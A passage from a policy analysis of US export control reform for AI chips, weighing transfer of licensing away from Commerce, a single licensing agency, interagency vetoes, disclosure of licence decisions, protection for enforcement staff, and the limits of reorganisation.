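On 6 December 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, suggested giving enforcement of export controls to the Treasury and State secretaries, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator knifes Howard Lutnick with 'Titanic' jab* (2026). A 2022 bill from Representative Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have moved the controls to the Defense Department, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Congress did not pass it.

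Moving screening away from promotion is meant to change *w*, the weight that officials put on sales. It would also put officials further from exporters, which could make capture harder. It would not help officials who are short of time, and they would probably have even less while they changed computer systems and managers. A department with no commercial staff might also understand the products less well.

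Kennedy's comparison with Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, weakens his case. He praised her as "very tough" on chips, yet she ran the same department with the same duty to promote trade. The departments that would take over screening have commercial interests too. The State Department helps to sell armed drones, and Treasury Secretary Bessent has said that Nvidia's exports need no further restrictions. Defense would give security more weight, but it sometimes favours exports because it wants cheaper and better technology, as it did with encryption. Trump is also unlikely to sign a bill that punishes a Commerce Secretary in whom he says he has complete confidence.

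Putting military and dual-use exports under one independent agency would avoid the choice between departments. Robert Gates, then Defense Secretary, proposed a single licensing agency in 2010, and the Obama administration planned a board of cabinet members to oversee it. Exporters would no longer have to work out which department controlled a product, as Hughes had to in 1995, when it went to the wrong one. The agency would have no sales targets. But reviewers in different departments now catch some of one another's mistakes. A merger could lose that check, and lobbyists would have only one office to win over.

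Congress never passed the law that Gates needed. Different committees oversee the two existing systems, and each would lose influence if the systems merged. Most bills that members of Congress have promoted in 2026 would leave licensing at Commerce and change how it works.

### Votes and vetoes

Another approach is to leave promotion where it is and give the security departments more power to stop a sale. This counters a licensing office that overvalues exports, and it can also catch risks that a hurried officer missed.

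Whether departments should get votes or vetoes depends on how serious mistakes are. Suppose three departments review each application. Each spots 60% of dangerous applications and wrongly objects to 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Dangerous sales stopped | Harmless sales blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three must object | 65% | 3% |
| Any one can block | 94% | 27% |

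If 5% of applications are dangerous, the veto is better when a diversion does more than about 17 times as much harm as a sale does good. If only 1% are dangerous, the threshold is about 85 times. A veto could therefore make sense for large chip orders from China but be far too restrictive for ordinary electronics. In practice, the departments read many of the same files, so their mistakes are related and a veto would stop fewer dangerous sales than the table shows.

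The main proposal in Congress would let other agencies propose changes to the Entity List, the export blacklist, and force the interagency committee to vote on them. Representative Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, sponsors the bill, the Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act. It responds to a long-standing complaint among some House Republicans that BIS is too lenient, according to Inside Trade's *House bill would allow agencies to sidestep BIS* (2026). In June, Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026).

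Wagner introduced her bill more than seven months before Bessent complained that Commerce "has the pen" on Megaspeed. The vote it requires would have shown whether the other departments wanted the company listed. But votes would take up officials' time, and a hasty listing could ruin a legitimate business or upset a trade negotiation. The bill would not change licensing, so the Commerce Secretary would still choose the official who first decides disputed licences.

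### Opening the files

Publishing licence decisions would let outsiders see whether officials had accepted a known risk, missed it or given in to lobbying. It would not stop a bad sale directly, but officials might take more care if they expected outsiders to read their decisions. American law keeps licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them serves the national interest. Exporters value this secrecy because applications can reveal their customers and prices to competitors. Smugglers could also learn from published decisions which buyers the government suspects. Publishing after a year or two, or publishing only totals by country and product, would reduce both problems.

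Congress has more access to licensing information than the public. The 2018 export control act lets the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction request it. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invoked a statutory power to demand records on AI chip enforcement, according to the committee Democrats' announcement, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). An August 2025 law also requires a yearly report to Congress on applications to sell to blacklisted companies.

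Members of both parties have supported disclosure, and a Republican chairman, Brian Mast, published the H200 records. But such disclosure depends on who holds those posts and whether they want to confront the administration. Wagner's European proposal, described earlier, would make publication routine.

### Protecting the enforcement staff

In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), several former Commerce officials alleged that the department under Lutnick had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, and they also described micromanagement. If true, these allegations point to a weakness that extra votes would not fix, because a case that a supervisor shelves never reaches a committee.

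Congress could let career investigators open cases and refer them to prosecutors without a political appointee's approval, and protect people who report interference. This would address capture, as well as pressure from above in individual cases. It would cost little, but fewer people could stop a weak or abusive investigation. Officials also sometimes have good reasons to delay a case, such as a parallel criminal inquiry.

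Protection is of limited use without a reliable budget. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million from BIS, 10.5 percent of its funding, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Six Democratic senators called the decision illegal. Three months later the administration asked Congress for a much larger budget. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) proposed raising enforcement spending from $54.7 million in fiscal 2024 to $158.1 million and more than doubling the number of officers who check exports abroad. Licensing spending would have risen only 18 percent, from $35.1 million to $41.4 million. That balance is questionable if the aim is to catch bad sales before they happen.

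Some lawmakers have focused on BIS's systems. Banks, now a senator, no longer leads with a transfer to the Defense Department. In May 2026 he urged BIS to buy modern software and data, saying its "antiquated" systems were holding back enforcement (Sen. Banks's office, *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would set aside $25 million a year for new systems until 2029. The money would come out of BIS's existing appropriation, which might leave less for staff.

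The Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act has gone further than most. A House committee approved it 43–1 in April 2026, according to the bill tracker Legilist. It would require BIS to put certain private instructions to exporters through its formal licensing process and to set up technical advisory committees, according to Congress.wiki. BIS used a private instruction of this kind to restrict Nvidia's H20. Formal procedures make favouritism harder, but they are slower, which matters when a new chip is about to ship. Outside experts would help officials understand the products, but many are likely to work for the companies that sell them. Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, have introduced a companion bill. In *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*, Cramer's office presents it as a way to keep exports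 from adversaries such as China.

### What separation cannot fix

None of these changes would have stopped the H200 sales, because the President wanted them. An independent licensing agency could have refused, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did over Tarapur, but the 1978 act let the President overrule the commission. Congress can bind a president only by writing the limit into law without a waiver. The chip measures that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill come closer to this. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). However, Congress would have to change a fixed limit each time the technology advanced, and limits can become outdated. The 40-bit limit on encryption, for example, stayed in place for years after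 students could break it.

Separating promotion from screening does not provide more inspectors either. After the Gulf oil spill, the Interior Department struggled to hire engineers and inspectors for its new safety bureau because oil companies paid much better. Competing with chip companies for staff would be just as hard. A new agency also needs its own lawyers, managers and computer staff before it can start checking buyers. The office that licenses imaging satellites is so small that it would be hard to divide at all.

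Other suppliers can undo an agency's refusal, however well the agency is designed. After the dispute over Tarapur, the United States and India agreed in 1982 that France would supply the fuel. Seven nuclear exporters, including France and the Soviet Union, had begun meeting in 1975 in response to India's test, and published common export guidelines in 1978. But their group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, did not adopt until 1992 the American condition that a buyer must open all its nuclear sites to inspection. That lowered *s*, which no reorganisation in Washington could have done. In 2008 the group exempted India from the condition at the urging of the United States, whose reactor makers were hoping for Indian orders.
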